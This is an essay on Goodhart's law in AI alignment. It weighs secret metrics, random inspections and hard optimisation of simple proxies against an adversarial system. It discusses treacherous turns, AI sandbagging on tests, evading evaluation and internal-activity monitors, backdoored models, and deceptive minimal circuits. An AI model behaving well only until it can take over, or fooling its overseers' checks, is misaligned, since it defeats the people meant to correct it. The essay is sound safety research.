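People choosing a metric want one that tracks V and does not cost much to collect, and few measures do both. An adversary that knows its judges' past decisions, published opinions and budget can therefore rule out most candidates before it sees any results.

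Watching the metric in use narrows the list further. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calculated how quickly this happens with ciphers. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. But English is so predictable that very few of those keys turn a coded message into readable text. Shannon estimated that about 30 letters usually leave only one solution. (He divided the logarithm of the number of keys by the redundancy of each letter, and rounded the logarithm down. Without the rounding, the answer is about 38.)

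A secret rule leaks in a similar way. If a judge always uses the same rule, chosen from 1,000 equally likely ones, each acceptance or refusal reveals at most one bit, so the adversary needs at least ten decisions to be certain of the rule. If it knows its judges well enough to cut the list to eight, three decisions may be enough. A more intelligent adversary cannot go below the minimum for a given list, but it can get closer to it by choosing informative things to try. The adversary also doesn't need to be certain. The ten-hour worker's V had already fallen from 5 to 3 when the worker was 90% sure which task would count.

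Discovering the metric depends more on access than on intelligence. An adversary can break into a computer or manipulate a person who knows the metric. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to understand their scorer, were far from superintelligent. Whether a developer can keep a metric secret from a much more capable system is an empirical question about security.

### The treacherous turn

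Even perfect secrecy would not stop an adversary that doesn't need to know the metric. In Garrabrant's description of the treacherous turn, V is doing what people want forever, U is doing what people want during training, while the system is too weak to take over, and W is whatever the system wants to do with the universe. While the system is weak, good behaviour serves W because it gives people no reason to shut the system down or change its goals. U and V therefore agree in every case the judge can observe, and diverge only once the system is strong enough to pursue W openly.

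*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical scenario in which good behaviour during testing misleads researchers. Driverless vehicles and military robots cause accidents at first, but have fewer as they become more intelligent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they release it. Once it is strong enough, it turns against them "without warning or provocation".

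The good test results in this story are real, but they all come from a period when an AI with harmful goals would also have behaved well. The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* explains why such an AI's behaviour would change at a certain level of ability. It may do best by cooperating and trading with others while it is weak, but once it is strong enough it can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

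Hiding which good behaviours count does not help against a superintelligent adversary. For example, a judge might value ten kinds of good behaviour and secretly measure three, chosen at random. The adversary passes only if it shows all three.

| Kinds of good behaviour the agent can manage | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 9 | 70% |
| 10 | 100% |

Secrecy works well against an agent that can manage only five of the ten, such as an employee with limited time. An agent that can manage all ten will pass whichever three the judge picks. That would be enough for Bentham, who wanted exam candidates to learn the whole syllabus, but V here also includes what the agent does after the exam, when it no longer has a reason to show any of the ten.

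Secrecy is expected to fail only if the agent can satisfy all the plausible metrics at once, which is impossible if some conflict. A judge could deliberately choose conflicting metrics, but then an honest agent could not satisfy them all either.

More testing does not solve the problem. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being misaligned in a way that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance of being a perfect mimic, which behaves well until it can take over. If the system passes enough tests, the developer can rule out the second possibility, and the chance that the system is aligned rises to 60/70, or about 86%. Passing more tests won't raise it further, because a mimic would pass them too.

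Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this. If two systems behave identically in every situation a test can produce, no test of behaviour can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere. In his example, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Both behave equally well in the tests because the guardrails are always there.

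The proof assumes that such a pair of systems exists, so it cannot show how likely a mimic is. To show that one is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. But he trained it to do this, and a model that developed the same behaviour without such training would be much stronger evidence.

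### Turns that do not look like good behaviour

Bostrom warns against thinking of the treacherous turn only as an AI behaving well so that people let it survive. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to give its successor similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassured the engineers and led them to trust the next system more.

An AI could also take a treacherous turn without having planned one. In another of Bostrom's examples, programmers give an AI the goal of making a project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and earning money, because it knows no other way. When it becomes intelligent enough, it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests could not have uncovered this plan, because the AI had not thought of it yet.

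The legal scholar John Danaher quotes other passages from Bostrom's book in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). In one, an AI deliberately fails some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm about its progress. Its programmers might secretly monitor its internal workings, but Bostrom expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to realise this and "adjust its thinking accordingly".

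The claim that an AI could defeat a hidden monitor of its internal activity is much stronger than the claim that it could control its behaviour. The AI would have to make its own computations look innocent to a method it has never seen, while still using them to plan. Greater intelligence might not give it that ability. Hiding a method of reading an AI's internal activity may therefore be more useful than hiding which behaviour counts, though how much more useful is an empirical question.

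### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

The best reply to the case against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second, which *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives in English, is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Under this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, users keep only the key secret, and they can replace it if the enemy learns it. The web page *Kerckhoffs' Principle* also gives Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system," which is known as Shannon's maxim.

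Shannon assumed that the enemy knows every possible key and how likely the sender is to choose each one, but not which one the sender chose. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic, because users should expect the enemy to discover their system eventually. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that an opponent finds out a player's strategy.

Shannon points out that a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, since an enemy who knows the system also knows the key. Similarly, a secret metric that people choose by careful judgement provides little secrecy if the adversary can predict their judgement.

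An adversary cannot predict a truly random draw. Shannon showed that a cipher can have perfect secrecy, meaning that the enemy learns nothing new about a message's contents by intercepting it, even with unlimited time and manpower to study it. A superintelligent enemy would therefore do no better than anyone else. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

A developer could apply the same idea to inspections. The developer publishes the rules, the penalties and the share of tasks that inspectors will examine, then uses a physical source of randomness to choose the tasks. If the draw happens after the system has finished its work, the system cannot predict the result or steal it in advance. The system must also be unable to alter the records that inspectors examine. Randomly sampled inspections may therefore work even against an adversary that could work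 out any secret criteria.

### How often would a judge have to inspect?

Game theorists analyse such arrangements as inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether somebody is obeying rules they have a reason to break. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that the inspector wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon and with as high a probability as possible.

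*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also considers an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because the inspector can announce how often inspections will happen without revealing when. The commitment is important because an inspector who finds no violations for years will be tempted to save money by inspecting less, and a patient adversary could wait for that.

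Let q be the probability of an inspection, B the adversary's gain from misconduct if there is no inspection, and L its loss if an inspector catches it. Good behaviour earns nothing either way. On average, misconduct then earns (1 − q)B − qL. An adversary that maximises its average payoff has no reason to misbehave if this is zero or less, which is the case when:

q ≥ B / (B + L)

(Lazear's speeding drivers kept their gain even when they paid the fine, so his fine K corresponds to B + L here.)

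| Gain B | Loss L | Lowest q that deters misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Inspecting one task in ten is enough when the adversary has much more to lose than to gain. When the gain is 99 times the loss, the judge has to inspect almost every task, so random sampling saves little work.

The formula assumes that inspectors always notice misconduct in the tasks they examine. If they notice it only a fraction d of the time, q has to be at least B / (d(B + L)). With B = 1 and L = 9, inspectors who notice misconduct half the time must examine 20% of tasks. Those who notice it a tenth of the time must examine every task, and those who notice it less often cannot deter it even by examining every task.

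All these quantities are likely to change in the adversary's favour as it becomes more capable. B rises because a more capable system can achieve more through a single undetected act, including taking over. d falls because the system gets better at hiding what it does. L falls as the system becomes able to resist shutdown. In Bostrom's example of an AI that expects a successor with similar goals, L could be close to zero even while people fully control the AI.

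At L = 0, the judge can still prevent misconduct by inspecting every task in time to stop it. But once the system is too strong to stop, it gains B whether or not anyone inspects, so even q = 1 does not deter it. Bostrom describes this as the point when it "no longer matters whether we find out". The random draw is as unpredictable as before, but it was useful only because the judge could act on what the inspectors found. A developer who relies on sampled inspections therefore has to limit what a system can gain from any single act and keep the power to respond.

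### Can the adversary tell when it is being inspected?

The q in the formula is the adversary's own estimate, based on everything it can see when it acts. Suppose a developer inspects 20% of tasks when 10% would be enough. If the system can sort the tasks into one half with a 35% inspection rate and another with a 5% rate, it has a reason to cheat on every task in the 5% half, even though the average is still 20%. Evaluation awareness in today's models suggests that they can already do some of this sorting.

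In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much such clues can matter:

gap in expected harm ≤ M × √(2I)

M is the greatest possible harm. I is the mutual information between what the system sees and whether it is under evaluation, or how much one reveals about the other, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.005, the gap is at most a tenth of M. If I is zero, the system must behave the same way on average whether or not anyone is evaluating it.

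The formula is reliable only when evaluation and real use are equally common, although the theorem appears to cover any frequency of evaluation. If inspectors examine 1% of tasks and the system recognises every inspection, I is about 0.056, and the formula limits the gap to a third of M. But a system that behaves perfectly under inspection and as badly as possible otherwise has a gap of M. For an inspection rate of q, the formula should use I / (2q(1 − q)) instead of 2I.

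With either version, drawing the tasks after the work is finished reduces I to zero, because nothing the system sees while working can depend on a draw that has not happened yet. This strongly supports random inspections, as long as the judge chooses among tasks that the system performs while it is weak. But the draw cannot hide whether the system is still weak. A system planning a treacherous turn needs to know whether anyone could still stop it, and it may be able to judge that from its own abilities and surroundings without knowing which tasks the inspectors will examine.

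A developer might also train a model to ignore the clues. Santos-Grueiro tried this on small models with planted faults, such as agreeing with a false claim when the user seemed to be a flat-earther. He trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to identify the context from the model's internal activity. He then trained the model to hide the context from the probe while still doing its task.

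In the flat-earth experiment on a Qwen model, the probe did no better than chance once the training pressure reached about 0.5, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the pressure reached about 1.0. Another experiment used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. They stopped doing so even though the probe could still detect the context. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped responding to the context.

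### Is a treacherous turn more than a possibility?

Danaher objects that Bostrom's reasoning could make all evidence of safety worthless. He compares it to sceptical theism, which holds that seemingly pointless suffering is not evidence against God because God may have reasons for it that humans cannot understand. Bostrom similarly discounts good test results because an AI may have plans that humans cannot detect. Danaher points out that, if an AI can also hide its intelligence, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson might already be dangerous and waiting for its chance.

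Danaher suggests that this may reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity. David Hume argued that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people sensibly ignore this in everyday life. But Danaher also considers the opposite conclusion, that if Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, people should perhaps worry even more than he does and stop AI research altogether.

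The comparison with Hume is only partly fair, because an agent with a different goal has a specific motive to behave well until it is strong, and the sun has no such motive. But Danaher is right that showing how something could happen does not show how likely it is. The 10% chance of a mimic in the earlier example was invented. If it had been 0.1%, the same tests would have left the developer 99.8% sure that the system was aligned.

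The argument does establish that hiding the criteria cannot separate an aligned system from one that meets every plausible criterion while it is weak. This follows from the definition of a mimic, and a random choice of criteria does not change it. Whether developers will ever face such a system depends on several empirical premises:

- Training produces a system with a lasting goal other than V.
- The system is capable enough to meet all the plausible criteria, including any that apply to its internal activity.
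- People eventually lose the power to stop it or impose a loss on it.
- It can tell when that has happened.

Developers may get some warning if these abilities arrive gradually. Bostrom allows that there could be a brief period after an AI realises that deception would help it and before it hides that realisation. An AI that overestimated its strength could also turn against its developers too early and fail, which would give them direct evidence about the systems they were building. A superintelligent adversary would be less likely to make that mistake, so the most useful warnings would probably have to come from weaker systems.

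## How could optimising a simple proxy very hard shut an adversary out?

A system that meets every plausible criterion while it is weak will pass even a metric that stays secret. In Garrabrant's other defence, the decision-maker can publish the proxy U, and relies on a thorough search to discard whatever an adversary has added.

The adversary in this setting is part of the search, and may be a source of candidate plans or one of the candidates. For example, an AI system proposing ways to reach Mars might slip in steps that serve W, or a candidate program might do a task well only as a means to its own goal.

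Writers on AI alignment call such a program an optimisation daemon. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives the example of natural selection, which optimises for reproductive fitness but produced humans, whose goals no longer reliably match it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls it mesa-optimisation when a trained model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimiser.

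Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes two conditions that would keep daemons out. Either the optimisation is too weak to create one, or the set of candidates is too restricted to contain one. Garrabrant's defence allows strong optimisation over a rich set of candidates, and is meant to make the adversary's candidates lose.

### The fastest way to Mars

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the true goal, V, is complicated and includes going to Mars. If the decision-maker runs a complicated search for a plan likely to get there, an adversary in the search may suggest building a superintelligence that takes people to Mars but also kills them. The proxy, U, does not penalise this plan. If a superintelligence makes arrival more likely, including it even raises the plan's score.

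Suppose U is the speed of getting to Mars, and the decision-maker optimises it very hard. A plan that just explains how to build a rocket quickly may be faster than one that involves building a superintelligence, so it might win. Garrabrant expects the winning plan to be deadly for reasons that involve no adversary, so the example illustrates excluding baggage, not choosing a good plan.

### How much slack can the search allow?

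Suppose the fastest plan takes 200 days and is clean, meaning an adversary has added nothing to it. An adversary submits the same plan with an extra 3-day step that serves W. The search accepts any plan within e days of the best, where e is the slack.

| Slack e | Slowest plan accepted | Could the search return the 203-day plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 205 days | Yes |
| 3 days | 203 days | Yes |
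| 1 day | 201 days | No |
| None | 200 days | No |

The same reasoning works for any proxy. Let U* be the best score available and c the amount by which the baggage lowers a plan's score. The clean version of a plan scores at most U*, so the loaded version scores at most U* − c. The search rejects everything below U* − e, so it rejects the loaded plan if c is greater than e.

Nobody has to recognise the baggage or understand its purpose. The adversary's intelligence matters only if it helps reduce the time the baggage adds. But a search with a slack of one day still lets through anything that adds a day or less. If copying a hostile program onto the ship's computer takes an hour, the slack has to be under an hour to exclude it.

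Reaching such a small slack takes a lot of searching. If one random plan in a million comes within a day of the best, the decision-maker has to try about three million for a 95% chance of finding one. The decision-maker also has to know how good the best plan is. If the search has found only the 203-day plan, that plan will look like the best. But if a calculation shows that physics rules out any journey shorter than 199.5 days, a 200-day plan must be within half a day of the best.

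### What the argument assumes, and how simplicity helps

The argument has four premises:

- *A clean plan is among the candidates.* If only the adversary knows a 190-day route, its loaded version takes 193 days and beats the honest 200-day plan.
- *Baggage lowers U.* The cost c has to be greater than the slack e.
- *Near-ties are rare.* If 1,024 plans fall within the slack and the adversary can influence which one the search returns, it can pick the one that best serves W without adding a step to any of them. That is as much control as ten yes-or-no choices.
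- *The adversary cannot alter how anyone measures U.* An adversary who can take 3 days off the estimate for its own plan gets the baggage in free.

A simple proxy makes it easier to find a clean plan, because checking each candidate takes little computation. A plan with 500 steps has 500 versions with one step missing. A computer that only has to calculate an arrival time can try them all and drop any step the journey doesn't need, whereas a panel of experts judging each plan as a whole couldn't get through that many.

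Simplicity also helps a proxy penalise baggage, but only if the proxy measures something that extra activity uses up, such as time, money, weight or computation. A score with many parts gives an adversary many ways to earn points, as the funder's scoring rule did by rewarding fashionable vocabulary. But the university's paper count was very simple, and splitting one paper into three still raised it.

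A proxy that is too simple can leave many plans tied or nearly tied. The simplest proxy for the Mars trip is whether the plan gets there, and every successful plan ties on that. Travel time in hours is almost as simple and separates the plans much better.

A simple proxy gives an adversary less to tamper with, since a clock and a confirmed landing are harder to corrupt than a panel's opinion. But the search compares plans before anyone has carried them out, so U is a predicted travel time, and the decision-maker has to protect the model that predicts it as well as the clock.

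If all four premises hold, the decision-maker can publish U. An adversary who knows that the fastest plan wins also knows that baggage would make its plan lose, so the best plan it can submit is one without baggage. The defence therefore meets Kerckhoffs's principle.

Publishing U may also help to supply the clean plan. Suppose one adversary submits a plan with 3 days of baggage. A rival with a different goal can remove those, add 2 days of its own and win. A third can then win with 1 day. As long as the adversaries don't collude, competition pushes the baggage down towards the slack. If U were secret, they would not know what to cut.

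### When the adversary is the shortest program

Garrabrant's other example of adversaries inside a search is the universal prior, which optimises a very simple proxy, program length, without limit. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of symbols. A program of L bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict the next symbol, the method discards every program that got an earlier symbol wrong and adds up the weights of the rest.

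The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that adversaries would control part of its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, goes through the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. Several kinds of program could do this:

- One simulates the person and their surroundings.
- One simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the person's typing. It may be shorter, because the early universe is simpler to describe than a person.
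- One simulates a different and simpler universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

The inhabitants of that other universe could work out that somebody is using the universal prior to make decisions. That would give them a reason to predict correctly until an important decision came up, and then give whatever prediction served W.

Xu estimates that describing such a universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. His model is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He thinks a program would need at least a million bytes to match everything observed before an important decision. The inhabitants could also concentrate on the one universe in a million and the one decision in a thousand that they care about. This would gain them a factor of a billion, which is worth about 30 bits of program length. Xu presents these figures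 as rough guesses.

One objection, which applies the baggage argument to program length, is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign should be longer than one that keeps predicting well, because it needs an extra instruction to switch. Xu replies that the program contains no such instruction, because the inhabitants of the simulation think of the strategy themselves while it runs. Their thinking adds running time, which the universal prior ignores, but no program length. So c in the slack argument is zero, and even a search with no slack cannot exclude them.

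Nobody can run the universal prior, and the argument remains disputed. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) questions Christiano's original 2016 blog post. In the discussion that followed, one side argued that understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it would have to take much less computing power than using it. The other replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency.

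Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a different doubt he once had. If a good predictor concludes that it may be in a simulation, perhaps people should believe that too, in which case the simulators' influence isn't an attack. Wyeth has since changed his mind "somewhat".

### Can the smallest circuit contain an adversary?

Simulating a universe takes a vast amount of computation, so a proxy that counted computation would heavily penalise this kind of baggage. In 2018 Christiano asked whether selecting purely for computational efficiency would exclude daemons. His *Open question* is about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and because a circuit has no loops, extra reasoning generally needs extra gates.

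Here U is smallness, and the search finds the smallest circuit that solves a given problem to a given standard. Christiano asks whether that circuit can be a daemon, and suspects not. A daemon has to do some reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", and a smaller circuit could "skip straight to the answer 'yes'".

Suppose a daemon uses 1,000,000 gates to make its predictions and 500 to decide whether to make them honestly. Replacing the 500 gates with a fixed "yes" gives the same answers on every test, so the circuit of 1,000,500 gates cannot be the smallest that gives them. The smaller circuit is also safer, because it lacks the gates that could make it stop predicting well.

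Christiano offers this as an intuition and says it is hard to prove, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. A proof would also have to leave out some problems, since a circuit that predicts a hostile player's moves may have to contain a model of that player.

The daemon's useful work may also be hard to separate from its scheming. In the worst case, cryptographic obfuscation mixes the two, and no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still solved the problem. This rules out the most natural kind of proof, although a smaller clean circuit might still exist. The problem is worse for anyone running a real search, which can only choose among the circuits it can find.

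### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger answered the following year with an argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, starts from tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". The quickest way to handle many different tasks of this kind may be to learn, which means searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that suits the task and then running it. The argument then goes as follows:

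1. Take a set of tasks, and let C be the smallest circuit whose average score across them is at least B. Assume that C works by searching for a policy and running it.
2. Assume that on at least one task in the set, the policy that C finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the whole set into a single large task. It begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, each with equal probability, and then continues exactly as that task would.
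4. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score across the original set. The circuits that score at least B on one are therefore the same circuits that score at least B on the other.
5. C is therefore also the smallest circuit for the large task. It still behaves deceptively whenever the random draw picks the bad task, so the smallest circuit for this single task is deceptive.

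The construction works because the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. Some invented costs show the difference:

| What the circuit searches for | Cost of searching | Cost of running the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy that works | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| The fastest policy that works | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The circuit in the top row has the lowest total, so it is selected. The policy it finds takes 40 more units to run than necessary, and some of that could be reasoning that serves W. Removing the waste would save 40 units but add 900 units of search. In Christiano's example, deleting the baggage always made the circuit smaller, but here the circuit with the cleaner policy is larger, so it isn't selected.

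A commenter objected to the first assumption, arguing that if selecting for small size removes unnecessary reasoning about whether to cooperate, it should also remove the search and leave the policies written into the circuit. Hubinger answered that as the number of tasks grows, storing a policy for each one eventually takes more gates than learning. If each stored policy took 10 gates and a learning algorithm took 10,000, learning would take fewer gates for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter still expected the fastest solution to rely more on good built-in rules of thumb than on search.

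Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property of a circuit. The deception on a set of tasks comes from the assumptions, and the proof extends it to a single task. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, and said he included the details about search to make the assumptions plausible. He also warned that the example does not apply straightforwardly to real machine learning. But the example does show that Christiano's intuition can fail if the smallest circuit has to learn.

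Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, questioned the link between efficiency and safety in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). Taylor argues that even a maximally efficient agent would contain daemons and spend part of its resources controlling them.

### Speed, length and slack

Christiano did not think the question about circuits mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. Later discussion has therefore covered proxies that combine speed and simplicity.

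The speed prior, one of these, gives a program that is L bits long and runs for t steps a weight proportional to 2^(−L)/t. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) notes that doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that is 20 bits shorter can therefore run about a million times as long and keep the same weight. The speed prior penalises long computation much less than a count of gates does, which, according to the post, makes it harder to argue that the prior is free of daemons.

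Xu thinks the speed prior might still reduce the influence of simulated civilisations, which would have to run for a very long time before they predicted anything. A reviewer of his post disagrees, arguing that the attack needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses expressed directly in terms of the AI's observations, and enough reasoning power to work out who might be simulating it. On this view, the attack could affect speed priors and neural networks too.

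How a developer measures speed also matters. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a survey of these proposals, describes an argument by Paul Colognese for selecting on a program's average running time instead of its maximum. Suppose the hardest input takes 1,000 steps and a typical one needs 200. If U depends only on the maximum, a program can spend 800 extra steps on every typical input without worsening its score, whereas each of those steps would worsen it if U depended on the average.

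With memory, deception takes less computation on either measure. A deceptive model that doesn't share its developers' goal still has to work out that goal to imitate a model that does. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, points out that a model with memory can store the answer and look it up. If working it out takes 1,000 steps and looking it up takes one, the model averages about 1.1 steps per task over 10,000 tasks. A search would need a slack smaller than that to exclude the model.

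One training proposal in the survey resembles a search with a small slack. The developer starts a model with a low limit on computation and raises the limit in steps until the model performs well enough. Suppose an honest solution needs 1,002 units of computation and a deceptive one needs 1,005. If the limit rises one unit at a time, only the honest solution is possible when the developer stops. If it rises ten units at a time, it goes from 1,000 to 1,010 and both solutions become possible in the same step. According to the survey, developers probably couldn't make the steps fine enough for a varied set of tasks, and the method would likely take too much computation to be competitive.

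Even very fine steps would not deal with Hubinger's construction, in which the selected program runs a search of its own. The fastest search would also have to select fast programs, a property the survey calls "forwarding". The survey describes one attempt to achieve this with a toy search that runs many programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keeps adding new ones. The developer can adjust how quickly the search adds programs relative to how long it runs each one, and so how strongly it favours short programs over fast ones. The aim was to find a setting at which the fastest search also finds the fastest programs, but the results were too erratic to reveal one.

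## When does hard optimisation of a simple proxy fail?

A search for the fastest plan to Mars will discard anything that slows the trip. That includes whatever an adversary has added, but also things the passengers need, which may include their air supply. Garrabrant concedes this about his own example, and expects the winning plan to include acceleration that people cannot survive and nanobots that never switch off.

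Suppose a ship had an engine strong enough to accelerate it for half the journey and brake it for the other half. Halving the travel time would take four times the acceleration. A trip of 78 million km would last about two days at 1 g (the pull of gravity on Earth) and about five hours at 100 g, an acceleration that would kill everyone aboard.

The decision-maker could add a rule, such as a limit of 3 g. The search would then save time by skimping on something the rule does not cover, such as radiation shielding. Every added rule brings U closer to V, but it also makes U less simple and gives adversaries more to exploit.

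### Where the correlation runs out

Hard optimisation can push a simple proxy into conditions where it no longer tracks the goal. This is called extremal Goodhart, and it can happen without an adversary. For example, people evolved a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce and eating it was associated with good nutrition. Now that they can get as much sugar as they like, the same taste makes them less healthy.

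Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which U and V are normally distributed and correlated, but the only possible options lie inside a circle around the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1, and the circle has a radius of 4.

| U of the chosen option | V that the correlation predicts | Highest V that the circle allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
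| 2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

The best of 100 random options has a U of about 2.5 and a V of about 2, so a moderate search works well. Getting U up to 3.9 takes about two billion random options, and V can then be no higher than 0.9. V is now determined by the limit on possible combinations of U and V, and the correlation between them no longer matters. Someone who looked only at ordinary options would not have seen this limit, because hardly any of them lie near it.

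### Which errors make strong selection harmful?

Even without such an edge, errors in U can make hard optimisation fail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the model U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of X, which describes how often very large errors occur.

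If the true value V and the error X both follow normal distributions, very large errors are extremely rare. The proxy U becomes less informative among the top options, but only slowly, and choosing a higher U still gives a higher V on average. Hard optimisation is dangerous when errors follow a power law, because huge errors are then rare but not negligible.

For example, suppose V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that X is at least 0.01, and that the chance of it exceeding a given size falls by a factor of about 5.7 whenever that size doubles. U then has a correlation of 0.999 with V, so it looks like an excellent proxy.

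| Options kept, ranked by U | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 5,000 | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

V can contribute at most 1 to the score U, so if an option has a U of 10, at least 9 of that is error. Errors that large are almost as likely to occur in a bad option as in a good one, so the most thorough search does little better than picking at random. If the errors had been normally distributed with the same spread, keeping fewer options would have brought V ever closer to 1.

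El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough threshold for errors with thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between U and V over all options, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This threshold is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious in the example above, where it gives about 5% but V peaks when just over 1% of options are selected.

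Thick tails can also help. If V has a thicker tail than the error, the highest scores belong mostly to exceptional options, and selecting harder makes U a better guide. An investor looking for the rare company that grows a thousandfold might be in this position. Before optimising hard, a decision-maker needs to know whether the best options are more extreme than the worst errors, which is hard to judge because ordinary data contain few examples of either.

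### When errors favour the bad options

If errors are independent of V, the worst result in the table is an average option. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When V and the error are jointly normal and V varies more than the error, V still rises without limit as the search intensifies, whether or not the two are correlated. They call this case "benign" because V keeps improving even though U stops being informative among the top options.

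In their other case, large errors occur mainly when V is low. V is never negative here, and selecting hard on U drives V towards zero. In one version, doubling the required U cuts the average V to a quarter.

In a version where large errors are rarer, the same doubling divides it by eight. This is the reverse of what we would expect from the independent case. It happens because, when large errors are rare overall, an option needs an even lower V to have a good chance of one.

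El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case where U and V differ in only one assumption. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. U estimates the user's satisfaction but underestimates how much their tastes shift. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best had a V of 56,539. The one with the highest U had a V of 986, less than 2% of the best, even though the correlation between U and V was 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

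None of these models includes an adversary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether an attacker could plant data that thickens the tail of the errors, but leave the question open. The funder's proposal C, with its extra score of 8, shows why an attacker would want to do this. An adversary can deliberately create a large error in the score of an option with a low V, and hard selection does the most damage when the two occur together.

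### When baggage costs nothing, or helps

Travel time penalises most baggage, but not baggage that can be added without delaying arrival. The arrival date depends on the longest chain of steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. If engineers must wait a month for a fuel tank, a plan can have them spend that month building something that serves W without delaying the launch.

The loaded plan then ties with the clean one at 200 days. If an adversary submits 99 loaded variations of the plan and the search breaks ties at random, the search returns a loaded one 99% of the time. A second measure, such as money or weight, can break the tie if the baggage adds to it.

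Some baggage makes the plan faster. Suppose a plan that begins by seizing every shipyard and launch site on Earth takes 190 days.

| Effect of the baggage | Loaded plan | Clean plan | What a search with no slack returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 days | 203 days | 200 days | The clean plan |
| Adds nothing | 200 days | 200 days | Either |
| Saves 10 days | 190 days | 200 days | The loaded plan |

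In the last row, the clean plan is among the candidates and the decision-maker measures travel time correctly, but the defence still selects the adversary's plan. A less thorough search might have missed that plan. This case is not unlikely, because control over money, equipment and people helps with almost any ambitious goal. The harder the decision-maker optimises for speed, the more such control helps.

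### When the adversary supplies every good option

The slack argument also depends on there being a clean plan that can win. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a thought experiment in which there may be none. People ask a superintelligent AI to design future worlds for them to inspect, and they will bring about any world they approve. The AI describes each world honestly, but it is secretly evil and chooses which worlds to show.

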